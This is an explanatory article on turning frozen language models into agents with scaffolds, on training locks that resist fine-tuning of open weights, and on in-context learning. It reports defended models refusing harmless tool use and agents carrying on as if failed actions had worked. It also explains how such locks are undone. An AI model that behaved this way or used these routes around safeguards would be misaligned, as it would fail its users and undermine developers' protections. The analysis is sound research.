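# Turning frozen language models into agents without training them

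## Frozen models, scaffolds and what makes an agent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. An agent is a language model plus a surrounding program that together pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Developers can build an agent by training the model further on long tasks, or they can leave the model unchanged and write a program that gives it a task, carries out the actions specified in its output and feeds back the results.

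Building agents without training has become relevant to AI policy. Some proposals for safer open releases would have developers publish models in a form that resists further training, to stop people from training a model released as a tool into an autonomous agent. How much protection this gives depends on how capable an agent people can build without training the model.

### Weights, and leaving them alone

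A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how likely each possible next token is. Training sets them. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. This produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, since a document could plausibly continue either way. Post-training is all the later training that makes a base model follow instructions, use tools or complete tasks. Agentic training is the part of post-training that uses multi-step tasks with tools. It trains the model to imitate good attempts or uses reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that led to success more likely.

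Using a model, which is called inference, doesn't change its weights. The computer passes the input through the weights, reads off the next token, and repeats. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the program around the model sends it the earlier messages again each time. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed for as long as people use it.

Developers often leave a model frozen because they don't have access to its weights. Companies such as OpenAI run many of their strongest models only on their own servers, so customers can only send and receive text. Customers can't train these models unless the company sells fine-tuning as a service. They can also lose access to a model entirely, as happened when OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its developer interface in October 2026.

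Other people have the weights but choose not to change them, because training takes skill and money. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, Lambert estimates that a standard reinforcement learning run for a small 9-billion-parameter agent takes eight nodes of Nvidia H100 chips for two to three days, plus about $3,150 for the isolated test environments. Rewriting a prompt costs almost nothing, and the change takes effect immediately.

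Finally, the developer may have added a training lock, a change made to the weights before release so that later training fails or becomes very slow. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a lock that slows training without changing the model's outputs, but also proves that an attacker who knows enough can undo it by making the model somewhat larger.

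These situations are much alike for somebody building an agent, because in each one the builder controls the text that goes into the model and decides what a program does with the text that comes out. Experiments on hosted models are therefore decent evidence about locked ones. If anything, they understate what the holder of a locked model can do, because that person can run as many attempts as the hardware allows and no company is monitoring the traffic.

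### The loop

The program around the model goes by the name of scaffold, or harness. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, describes agents as foundation models coupled with an execution loop, and the loop is simple enough to write out:

1. The scaffold assembles the input: general instructions, a description of each available tool and the arguments it takes, and the task.
2. The model writes a reply. Usually this holds some reasoning, which researchers call a thought, and then an action in a fixed format, such as the name of a tool with its arguments.
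3. The scaffold halts the model there, parses the action (picks the tool and arguments out of the text), checks that its rules allow it, and runs it.
4. The scaffold appends the model's reply and the tool's result to the input.
5. It sends the longer input back to the model and goes round again until a stop rule applies. The model may write a final message that requests no tool, or the run may reach a limit on steps, time or money.

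The halt in step 3 matters because a model that continues text can, if left running, make up a tool result and then continue from it.

Lambert writes the whole cycle in about a dozen lines of Python and remarks that "the model's only power is emitting tokens." The scaffold reads those tokens and carries out any resulting actions on a real computer.

Xu also gives the loop in symbols, and the notation makes the role of a frozen model quite exact. At step $t$ the scaffold takes an observation $o_t$ from the environment and retrieves relevant memory $m_t$. The model, written $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with weights $\theta$, then proposes an action:

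$$\tilde{a}_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$$

A validation stage checks the proposal, and running the approved action changes the environment from $\mathcal{E}_t$ to $\mathcal{E}_{t+1}$ and the memory from $\mathcal{M}_t$ to $\mathcal{M}_{t+1}$. The model, whose weights $\theta$ have no time index, is the same function at every step, but the system as a whole can behave differently at step 50 than at step 1 because the environment and memory have changed.

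Commercial agents run on the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each call to the model includes the entire history so far, so each input begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the history can then exceed the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. Once the history passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from that, a step called compaction. The scaffold therefore does much of the record-keeping that the model appears to do on long tasks.

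An invented example shows how the parts work together. An online shop has a function that computes how many pages a list of products needs, and one of the function's tests fails. The model's task is to make the tests pass. The model can output requests for the scaffold to run a command, read a file or edit a file.

On the first call, the model outputs a plan to look at the failure and a request to run the test command. The scaffold runs the tests and appends the output, which shows that the function returned 3 pages for 20 items at 10 per page, when the correct number is 2. On the second call, the model requests the file, and the scaffold appends its contents, including the line `return items // per_page + 1`, where the double slash divides and rounds down. On the third, the model identifies the `+ 1` as the cause and requests an edit that deletes it. On the fourth, it requests the tests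 again. The 20-item test now passes, but a 21-item test that used to pass now fails because the function returns 2 pages instead of 3. On the fifth call, with that result in its input, the model requests an edit that changes the line to `return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page`, which rounds up. On the sixth, it requests the tests again, and they all pass. On the seventh, it outputs a short message saying that the bug is fixed. The message contains no tool request, so the scaffold stops.

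All seven calls used the same weights. The model made a mistake on the third call and fixed it on the fifth because its input by then included a test result that the third call lacked. The full record of such an attempt (the task, the model's text, its actions and their results) is called a trajectory. If the scaffold discards the trajectory, the model will be just as likely to delete the `+ 1` the next time it attempts the task.

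Whether this system counts as an agent also depends on when it must ask a person for permission, which is set outside the weights. Codex, according to Bolin, puts instructions on when to ask the user for permission to run a command near the start of the model's input. The same model in the same loop is an assistant if the scaffold waits for a person to approve every command, and an agent if the scaffold runs commands without waiting. A developer who releases a model "as a tool" is describing an intended use, but other people can build scaffolds that run it as an agent.

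### ReAct and AutoGPT

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern of alternating thoughts and actions. Researchers had mostly studied written reasoning and the choice of actions separately, and ReAct put both into one stream of text. It expanded what the model may produce at each step from the possible actions $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. A thought doesn't affect the outside world, but it joins the context and so influences every later step. The researchers used Google's PaLM-540B, which the paper describes as frozen, and put one to six worked examples in the prompt.

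This approach did very well for its time on two tests of acting: ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shop stocked with real Amazon listings. With one or two examples, the prompted model beat systems that other researchers had trained on thousands of task instances or more, by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld and 10 on WebShop.

The model did less well at question answering. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, it could search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, or finish with an answer, and the scaffold stopped it after seven steps. It answered 27.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.7% for the same model without tools or written reasoning and 67.5% for the best trained system. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of the failures by hand and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning. These included cases where the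 model got stuck repeating the same thought and action, a pattern peculiar to ReAct.

The ReAct experiment that made agents-by-prompting popular also contained early evidence for agentic training. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful trajectories, it became the best of the four, and the fine-tuned 8-billion model beat the 62-billion model prompted with any of the four methods. These models are four years old and weak by current standards, so the sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

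A separate dispute concerns why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance to close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, affected the results. If this is right, the prompt gave the model something closer to a template than a general ability to plan. Even so, the frozen model completed the tasks, and Lambert describes ReAct's loop of interleaved reasoning and acting as the pattern every modern agent still uses.

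AutoGPT brought the idea to the public. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a video game company, released it on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 break it into subtasks and work through them with web browsing and file tools. AutoGPT became the top trending project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Users found that it got stuck in loops, repeating a subtask it had already attempted, and that every step cost money. AutoGPT had to use a frozen model because nobody outside OpenAI could alter GPT-4's weights.

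Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tested several models in this scaffold on 134 ALFWorld games. GPT-4 succeeded in 48.5%, compared with 30.6% for a specialist system trained on expert demonstrations. Claude succeeded in 8.2% and GPT-3.5 in 7.5%. Vicuna, an open-weight model, scored zero, and on WebShop it could not write replies in the format the scaffold needed. The researchers suspected that Claude and GPT-3.5 would have done better with full worked examples, so the comparison probably exaggerates their gap with GPT-4. Even so, success rates on ALFWorld with the same scaffold ranged from zero to nearly half, depending on the model.

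### Having an agent and having a reliable one

GPT-3.5 inside AutoGPT was an agent because it pursued a goal over many steps without anyone approving them. It was also a bad agent, and a lot of confusion about what scaffolds can do comes from failing to separate whether a system is an agent from how well it performs. Making an agent takes a loop and a model that keeps to the required format. How often the agent succeeds can be measured in several ways.

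The plainest measure is pass@1, the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. To estimate it, a tester runs the agent $n$ times on a task, with $n$ at least $k$, and counts $c$ successes. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of those runs, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures, so the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

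averaged over the tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 8 runs. Its pass@1 is $1 - 6/8 = 0.25$. For four attempts, 15 of the 70 possible selections contain only failures, and pass@4 is $1 - 15/70$, about 0.79.

Putting the measured pass@1 into $1 - (1 - p)^k$ gives 0.68 here. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the estimator, warns that this shortcut gives consistently low estimates. Because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, chance errors in the measured $p$ on average raise the estimated probability that all $k$ attempts fail.

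Pass@k suits work where a check can pick out the good attempt and the bad ones cost little, as with code that has tests. A customer service agent that gets one refund right in four tries is no use to anybody. For such cases Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed the opposite measure, which they write pass^k: the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. Its estimator is $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, and a plainer name for it is the all-runs rate. For the agent with 2 successes in 8 runs, the two measures come apart quickly:

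| Attempts ($k$) | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0 |

Both estimates assume that attempts do not affect each other. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states this assumption for code, where each sample must be an independent draw from the model. The condition is harder to meet for agents that act on the world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that earlier attempts must leave the outside state unchanged for later ones. A benchmark can reset its database between runs, but an agent that has cancelled the wrong customer's booking has changed the problem its next attempt faces. A high pass@k from a test environment then overstates the agent's chance of succeeding through repeated attempts.

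Current models succeed on a single attempt much more often than they succeed on every attempt. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and checked the final state of the database each time. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5% and solved 47.5% of tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, had a pass@1 of 57.4% but solved only 17.6% of tasks in all 20 runs.

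The results for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, show where the difference comes from. Its pass@1 was 51.7%, its pass@20 89.4% and its all-runs rate 10.9%. If it had had an independent 51.7% chance of solving each task on each run, it would have solved only about two tasks in a million on all 20 runs, so the tasks clearly differed in difficulty. It solved about 11% of tasks on every run, never solved another 11% or so, and solved the remaining 78% on some runs but not others. On most of this benchmark, then, the model could succeed, but not reliably. Across models, about 80% of failures were in a category Li and colleagues call tool usage, in which the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes went on as if the action had worked.

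The all-runs rate mixes ability with consistency, since an agent needs both to score well. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which divides reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the damage from failures. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They found that reliability improved only slightly across 15 models released over 24 months, despite large gains in ability.

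The right measure depends on who is using the agent and for what. Someone looking for a software flaw on a private test machine can discard nineteen failed attempts and keep the one that worked, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds loses money on each failure.

### What is left for a training lock to prevent

The loop uses only the model's outputs, and the kind of lock that Rosati and colleagues describe doesn't change them. A locked model should therefore work in a scaffold as well as an unlocked one. If prompts and programs are enough to make an agent, what does blocking weight updates prevent?

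For a model that already had plenty of agentic training before its release, the answer "very little" looks hard to avoid. But Lambert calls tool use "a trained skill", and the AutoGPT comparison suggests that a scaffold cannot do much for a model that lacks it. If a model had little or no agentic training, a lock might keep it from becoming more than an agent that succeeds now and then. That would help against some users, though hardly at all against the person with the private test machine. How much it would help depends on how far worked examples, external memory and repeated attempts can make such a model reliable without changing its weights.

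## Making weights hard to train, and what that leaves unchanged

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the computer measures how wrong the model is on some examples (the loss), works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of these moves. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, often needs very few steps. Rosati and colleagues restored knowledge of dangerous biology to a Llama 3.1 model in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate, after an existing method called ELM had suppressed it. A training lock has to either make fine-tuning take an enormous number of steps or make those steps ruin the model.

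Some locks make every kind of training difficult without changing the model's behaviour. Others change how the model behaves on a forbidden subject and are meant to block training on that subject only. The difference matters a great deal once somebody puts the locked model in a scaffold.

### Same function, steeper loss

Spectral Deformation, a method Rosati and colleagues published in February 2026 to make weights hard to train, changes the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes as the weights move) without changing the model's behaviour. Where curvature is high, a long step downhill overshoots the minimum and lands at a higher loss on the other side, and the next step overshoots by more. If the largest curvature is $L$, plain gradient descent is stable only while the learning rate stays below about $2/L$, so higher curvature requires smaller steps.

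A model with two weights is enough to show the trick. Let $y = c \cdot w \cdot x$, with one training example, $x = 1$, whose correct answer is 2. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(cw - 2)^2$, and $c = 1$, $w = 2$ fits perfectly. At a perfect fit the second derivatives of the loss form the matrix

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w^2 & cw \\ cw & c^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

whose eigenvalues are 0 and $c^2 + w^2$. The largest curvature is therefore $1 + 4 = 5$. Now divide $c$ by 1,000 and multiply $w$ by 1,000, so that $c = 0.001$ and $w = 2000$. The model still returns $2x$ for every $x$, but the largest curvature is now about 4,000,000, and the largest stable learning rate has dropped from 0.4 to 0.0000005.

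Suppose someone wants to retrain this model to answer 3, using a learning rate of 0.1. In the original version, one step moves $c$ to 1.2 and $w$ to 2.1, which brings the answer closer to 3, at 2.52. In the altered version, one step at the same learning rate moves $c$ from 0.001 to about 200, and the answer becomes roughly 400,000.

A tiny learning rate avoids the explosion, and it works well in a model this small: at a rate of 0.00000025, the altered version reaches 3 in a single step. In a larger model, however, the same rate would make the other weights train very slowly. If we add a third weight with a separate loss of curvature 1 and train everything at a rate of $1/L$, the third weight's error falls below 1% of its starting value in 21 steps when $L = 5$, but takes about 18 million steps when $L = 4{,}000{,}000$. On real hardware it may never get there, because computers store weights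 to limited precision and a small enough update leaves the stored value unchanged.

Standard results in optimisation give the general link between curvature and training time. If the curvature never exceeds $L$ and the weights start at distance $D$ from their destination, gradient descent is guaranteed to bring the slope below $\epsilon$ within

$$k = \frac{(L D)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. In a bowl-shaped region, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to bring the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum in about $\sqrt{2LD^2/\epsilon}$ steps. Raising $L$ a hundredfold multiplies the first figure by 10,000 and the second by 10. Both are worst-case figures, so it takes experiments to show that ordinary fine-tuning slows down too.

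In a real network, $w$ becomes a weight matrix. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and those factors are its singular values. Any weight matrix $\theta$ splits into $U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values and $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect. Spectral Deformation then runs once, before release:

1. Choose a few layers and split each one's weight matrix in this way.
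2. Multiply the largest few singular values by a large number $\alpha$. This gives $\tilde\Sigma$ and a new matrix $U \tilde\Sigma V^\top$.
3. Insert an extra layer straight after it, with weights $U \Sigma \tilde\Sigma^{-1} U^\top$, which shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

Multiplying the two matrices gives the original matrix, $U \Sigma V^\top$. The extra layer corresponds to $c$ in the toy model. Rosati and colleagues prove that the curvature of the whole network's loss has a lower bound that rises with the largest singular value of a single weight matrix, so altering a few layers can be enough. They altered ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in under 15 seconds.

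They tested the lock on Llama 3.1 8B by raising 25 singular values in each of five layers. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, every attempt to retrain the model on biology questions broke down within about 20 steps, at all five learning rates tested. They counted a run as broken down once the model had become twice as bad at predicting ordinary text. Even with $\alpha$ at a billion, scores on four tests of general ability changed by at most one point. On GPT-OSS-20B, an $\alpha$ of 10,000 prevented retraining, but 1,000 did not.

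The lock blocks all training, whatever the data. This appeals to people worried about tools becoming agents, because nobody has to specify in advance which data would turn the model into an agent. But it also prevents a hospital from fine-tuning the model on its own records, and adapting models to local needs is a large part of why people want open weights.

Rosati and colleagues prove that a knowledgeable opponent can undo a broad class of locks, those that work by slowing convergence, with only a linear increase in the size of the model. In their experiment on a model of 360 million parameters, undoing an $\alpha$ of 100,000 meant making the model about four times larger, and undoing an $\alpha$ of 10 million meant making it about ten times larger. A hundredfold increase in $\alpha$ therefore required the opponent's model to be only about two and a half times larger. They conclude that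 such locks are useful against accidents and people with little computing power, but can't provide security against a capable adversary.

### Locks aimed at one subject

A developer who wants to leave harmless fine-tuning possible has to tell the lock what to forbid. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this by rehearsing the attack. Their method, TAR, starts from a model in which the developer has already suppressed the forbidden knowledge. It then simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, measures how much the attacker recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. It repeats this 750 times while a second term holds behaviour on ordinary text in place:

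$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{TR}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first loss is low when the model still lacks the withheld knowledge after the attack, and the second is low when the model remains useful before any attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. Across up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the model averaged 35.2% on the biology questions, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by about 10.6 percentage points. A version meant to protect the model's refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded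 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

These results have not held up well in later tests. When Rosati and colleagues retested TAR on a newer Llama model, the protection worked at the lowest of five learning rates, but at the other four the model regained the biology knowledge within about 130 training steps on average.

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) accept that somebody will train the model, and they aim to make the resulting model useless. If $g_a$ is the gradient on harmful examples and $g_b$ is the gradient on ordinary ones, a small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the harmful loss changes the ordinary loss by about $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$. Their method, SEAM, adjusts the weights until the two gradients point in opposing directions. The dot product is then negative, so each step towards harmful answers raises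 the ordinary loss and the model loses some of its general ability.

SEAM was tested on Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset. Light fine-tuning on this data left the models harmless, and heavy fine-tuning made them useless. The models could still learn legitimate tasks, such as sorting news stories and solving maths problems.

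Gradient sealing, from September 2026, aims to block abilities the model doesn't yet have, so it comes closest to the idea of releasing a tool that cannot become something else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, use the fact that many units inside a language model act as gates. The gradient that reaches a gate's weights is proportional to the slope of the gate's response. When the gate's input is strongly negative, that slope is close to zero, so the gate passes on almost no learning signal.

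The method briefly trains a throwaway copy of the model on samples of the forbidden material and records which gates open further. It then trains the original weights to keep those gates' inputs strongly negative on such material, suppress forbidden answers, and preserve normal behaviour.

The results are mixed. On WMDP biology questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.1% after an attack, against 65.4% without a defence, but an older method that only suppresses knowledge did almost as well, at 34.8%. Li and colleagues also used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, to test whether the lock could stop a model from learning facts it had never seen. It helped with some of the smaller models. In the realistic case, where the defender has not seen the attacker's exact examples, it did not help with the largest, Qwen3.5-9B. After five passes through the attacker's data, that model's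 score for reproducing the forbidden answers was 92.9% with the lock and 90.9% without it.

Such defences have done poorly in broader tests. *TamperBench* (2026) covers 21 open-weight models, some with defences and some without, under nine kinds of tampering, and finds that current defences largely fail. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) evaluates three open-weight models and finds that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning are also weak against methods that need no training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that practical defences can at most make harmful fine-tuning onerous, since enough training on enough data will undo any safeguard.

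### Nobody seems to have locked out autonomy

TAR, SEAM and gradient sealing have been tested on facts, exam-style questions and refusals, but not on blocking tool use or autonomy. There appears to be no published test in which a developer hardens a model against agentic training and someone then tries to train it into an agent.

The closest work is on unlearning, which removes an ability the model already has. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers studies that extend unlearning to learned tool use, but finds that their results support claims only about specific configurations. One such method, ToolDelete, removes a model's ability to use particular tools, which is a much narrower effect than preventing it from learning to use any tool.

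In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove the skill of writing Perl programs from the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. They tested the skill by running the model's programs, and required that performance on Python, Bash and general text drop little. Edits to a single layer removed the skill fairly cleanly in all five runs, but training on eight examples then restored at least half of what the model had lost in each run. Edits to all 36 layers were hard to control. In one run the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, and in others Bash performance suffered before enough of the Perl skill had been removed. These results show that a skill can be hard to separate from related skills, but they don't show that locking a skill is impossible, because the methods were designed for removal rather than locking.

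Training for autonomy would probably be even harder to block. Every lock aimed at a subject requires one set of examples to forbid and another to protect. In agentic training, the examples show a model reading files, running commands, noticing errors and trying again, and nearly all of that also belongs in the protected set for any model sold as a coding tool. SEAM, for instance, requires the gradients from the forbidden and protected examples to point in opposing directions, which is hard to achieve when the two sets look alike. Casper and colleagues raise a similar doubt about filtering pretraining data in areas where harmful and useful abilities are closely linked, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

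*Self-Destructive Language Models* and most of its rivals defend against training a model to imitate harmful examples, but agentic training often uses reinforcement learning. *Token Buncher* (2025) presents the one defence aimed at harmful reinforcement learning. It makes the model's responses to harmful requests less varied. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts and reinforces the better ones, so it has little effect if all the attempts are the same. The method targets only harmful requests and deliberately leaves other training possible. A version aimed at agents would have to reduce variety on ordinary multi-step tasks, which would also reduce what a user gains from repeated attempts with the weights frozen. That version might be worth testing, but it would change the model's outputs and make the model a worse tool.

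### Same outputs, same agent

For a lock that leaves outputs unchanged, the consequence for scaffolds follows from a short derivation. Let $h_t$ be the whole record before the model's $t$-th call. The scaffold builds an input $x_t$ from that record by some rule $S$, which may involve chance. The model writes an output $a_t$. The environment $E$, meaning everything the tools touch, returns a result $o_t$. The probability of a complete trajectory $\tau$ with $T$ calls is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

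$$P_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} S(x_t \mid h_t)\; \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)\; E(o_t \mid h_t, x_t, a_t)$$

The weights $\theta$ appear only in the middle factor. If a locked model with weights $\theta'$ gives every output the same probability as the original for every input, then each middle factor is the same for both models, and so is the product. Every scaffold that uses only the model's outputs therefore produces the same distribution of trajectories with either model. In the online-shop example, the locked model would be exactly as likely as the original to delete the `+ 1`, and to fix the mistake after seeing the failed test.

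Anything calculated from trajectories is then also the same, including pass@1, pass@k, the all-runs rate and the frequency of disastrous mistakes. The result also holds for external memory, since the notes are part of the record, and for a person who tries a hundred prompts and keeps the best, since they choose by looking at outputs.

The argument still approximately holds if the lock slightly changes the model's outputs. Suppose that, for every input, the lock changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most $\epsilon$. Over $T$ calls, the probability of any set of trajectories then changes by at most $T\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and 200 calls, the agent's success rate changes by at most two percentage points. A benchmark score within a point of the original doesn't establish such a small $\epsilon$, because a model can change many individual answers and keep the same average.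 For Spectral Deformation, the algebra is better evidence because it shows that the original and locked models compute the same function, apart from rounding.

Rounding does matter to the many people who run open models in compressed form, with each weight stored in fewer bits. Rosati and colleagues report that compressing a locked model destroyed its numerical stability. The extra layers also take up memory. When they altered every layer of their 360-million-parameter model, it grew to 876 million parameters. The locked model might not run properly on a single small graphics card, with or without a scaffold. The derivation also doesn't cover programs that read or alter the model's internal activity, since those depend on more than its outputs.

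This is consistent with the evidence that locks can slow training. Trainability depends on gradients, and two models with identical outputs can have very different gradients, as the two versions of $y = cwx$ do. Li and colleagues construct a similar pair in their paper on gradient sealing to argue that suppressing a model's answers doesn't stop it from learning them later. Because gradients can differ while outputs stay the same, making a model hard to train also needn't weaken any agent built on it.

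The argument fails for locks that change outputs, including TAR, SEAM and gradient sealing. The researchers tested general ability with exams, conversation and single answers, so we don't know how much these locks would harm an agent. TAR's version for refusals lowered the model's score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, which gives little reason to expect a better agent.

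Another kind of safety training, which teaches models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, can badly damage their ability to use tools. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested small models defended in this way on 97 harmless multi-step tasks. On the first step, before any tool had returned anything, the original models produced a valid action about 97% of the time. Four of the five defended models did so only 23% to 54% of the time, because they refused to use the tools or wrote requests that the scaffold couldn't parse. One defended version of Mistral-7B ran out of steps on 99% of the tasks, compared with about half for the original. But the fifth defended model, trained by Meta, produced valid first actions 94.8% of the time, so this damage is avoidable.

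A developer who deliberately released a model that fails when run in a loop would also break assistants whose users approve each command, because they run in the same loop as agents. Neither works if the model can't write a valid tool request. To fail only as an agent, the model would need to detect from its input that nobody was approving its actions, but whoever builds the scaffold writes that input.

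When a lock does remove something from a model's outputs, tools can sometimes restore it. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model forget facts about public figures, which cut its score on those facts from 57.7 to 44.6. With tools such as web search, the same model scored 68.6, higher than the original model scored without tools. They then trained the model not to look up the forgotten facts, while trying to preserve its use of tools for everything else, and the score fell to 47.5.

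Tools don't always have this effect. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), adding an external memory raised average scores on forgotten facts, but adding web search lowered them in all six combinations of model and method. Search also lowered scores on the facts the models were supposed to keep, so the most likely explanation is that the agents searched badly.

A scaffold can restore facts most easily, because one successful search puts a fact into the model's input. Skill at choosing the next action has to come from the weights or from what the model can learn from its input.

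## What examples and instructions in the prompt can teach

A model's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so a builder can change what a frozen model does by changing its input. Given only "3 →", a language model could plausibly continue in many ways. Given "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →", it will very likely continue with 6. This is called in-context learning. Examples or instructions change the model's behaviour only while they stay in the input.

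Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass information between parts of the input through attention layers. At each position, an attention layer produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. The matrices that produce these lists stay fixed during use, but the sum depends on everything in the input, including any examples.

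### A training step without any training

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives one well-known account of in-context learning. It shows that a single layer of linear attention can do the same calculation as one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. Linear attention leaves out softmax, the usual step that turns the match scores into shares adding up to one.

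The arithmetic is short. Suppose we want to fit $y = wx$ to the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), starting from $w = 0$, and then predict $y$ for a query of 3. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (wx_i - y_i)^2$, and its gradient is

$$\sum_i (wx_i - y_i)\,x_i = (0-2)\times 1 + (0-4)\times 2 = -10$$

A step of size 0.2 moves $w$ from 0 to $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, and the prediction for 3 is 6.

Now write the prediction without ever working out $w$. For a step of size $\eta$ from zero and a query $x_q$, it is

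$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

This is linear attention, with $x_i$ as the keys, $x_q$ as the query and $y_i$ as the values. The sum is $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 0.2 \times 30$, which is again 6. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of adding it up, so the matching step size in their version is 0.4.)

The layer gets the right answer without storing the number 2 anywhere. But its fixed weights include the step size, which doesn't suit every set of examples. With (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, the same layer returns 12. A layer that learns well from examples must therefore have learned a suitable step size during training. Von Oswald and colleagues found that this can happen when they trained a linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples each. Its errors matched those of one step of gradient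 descent. Stacks of several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for curvature.

The lock that Rosati and colleagues describe can't affect learning from the prompt, because this learning doesn't change the stored weights. Its step size is also part of the function the model computes, which the lock leaves unchanged.

### Is this what large models do?

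Language models probably don't literally learn from examples in the prompt by gradient descent. The construction shows what a transformer could do with suitable weights, and the experiments used models trained only on regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, looked for the same mechanism in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, and found several mismatches.

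One difference is how much the order of the examples matters. Order has no effect on gradient descent on a batch, which adds up the contributions of all the examples. When Shen and colleagues put eight labelled news stories into the prompt in ten different orders, the model's output varied much more than it did after fine-tuning on the same stories, even with training methods that are somewhat sensitive to order. The weights also don't seem to fit the construction, which at LLaMA's size would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero. The real matrices are far less sparse.

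In the same experiments, prompting worked better than fine-tuning when only a few examples were available. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy at sorting the news stories by topic. Fine-tuning on 512 raised it to 69%, comparable to prompting with far fewer.

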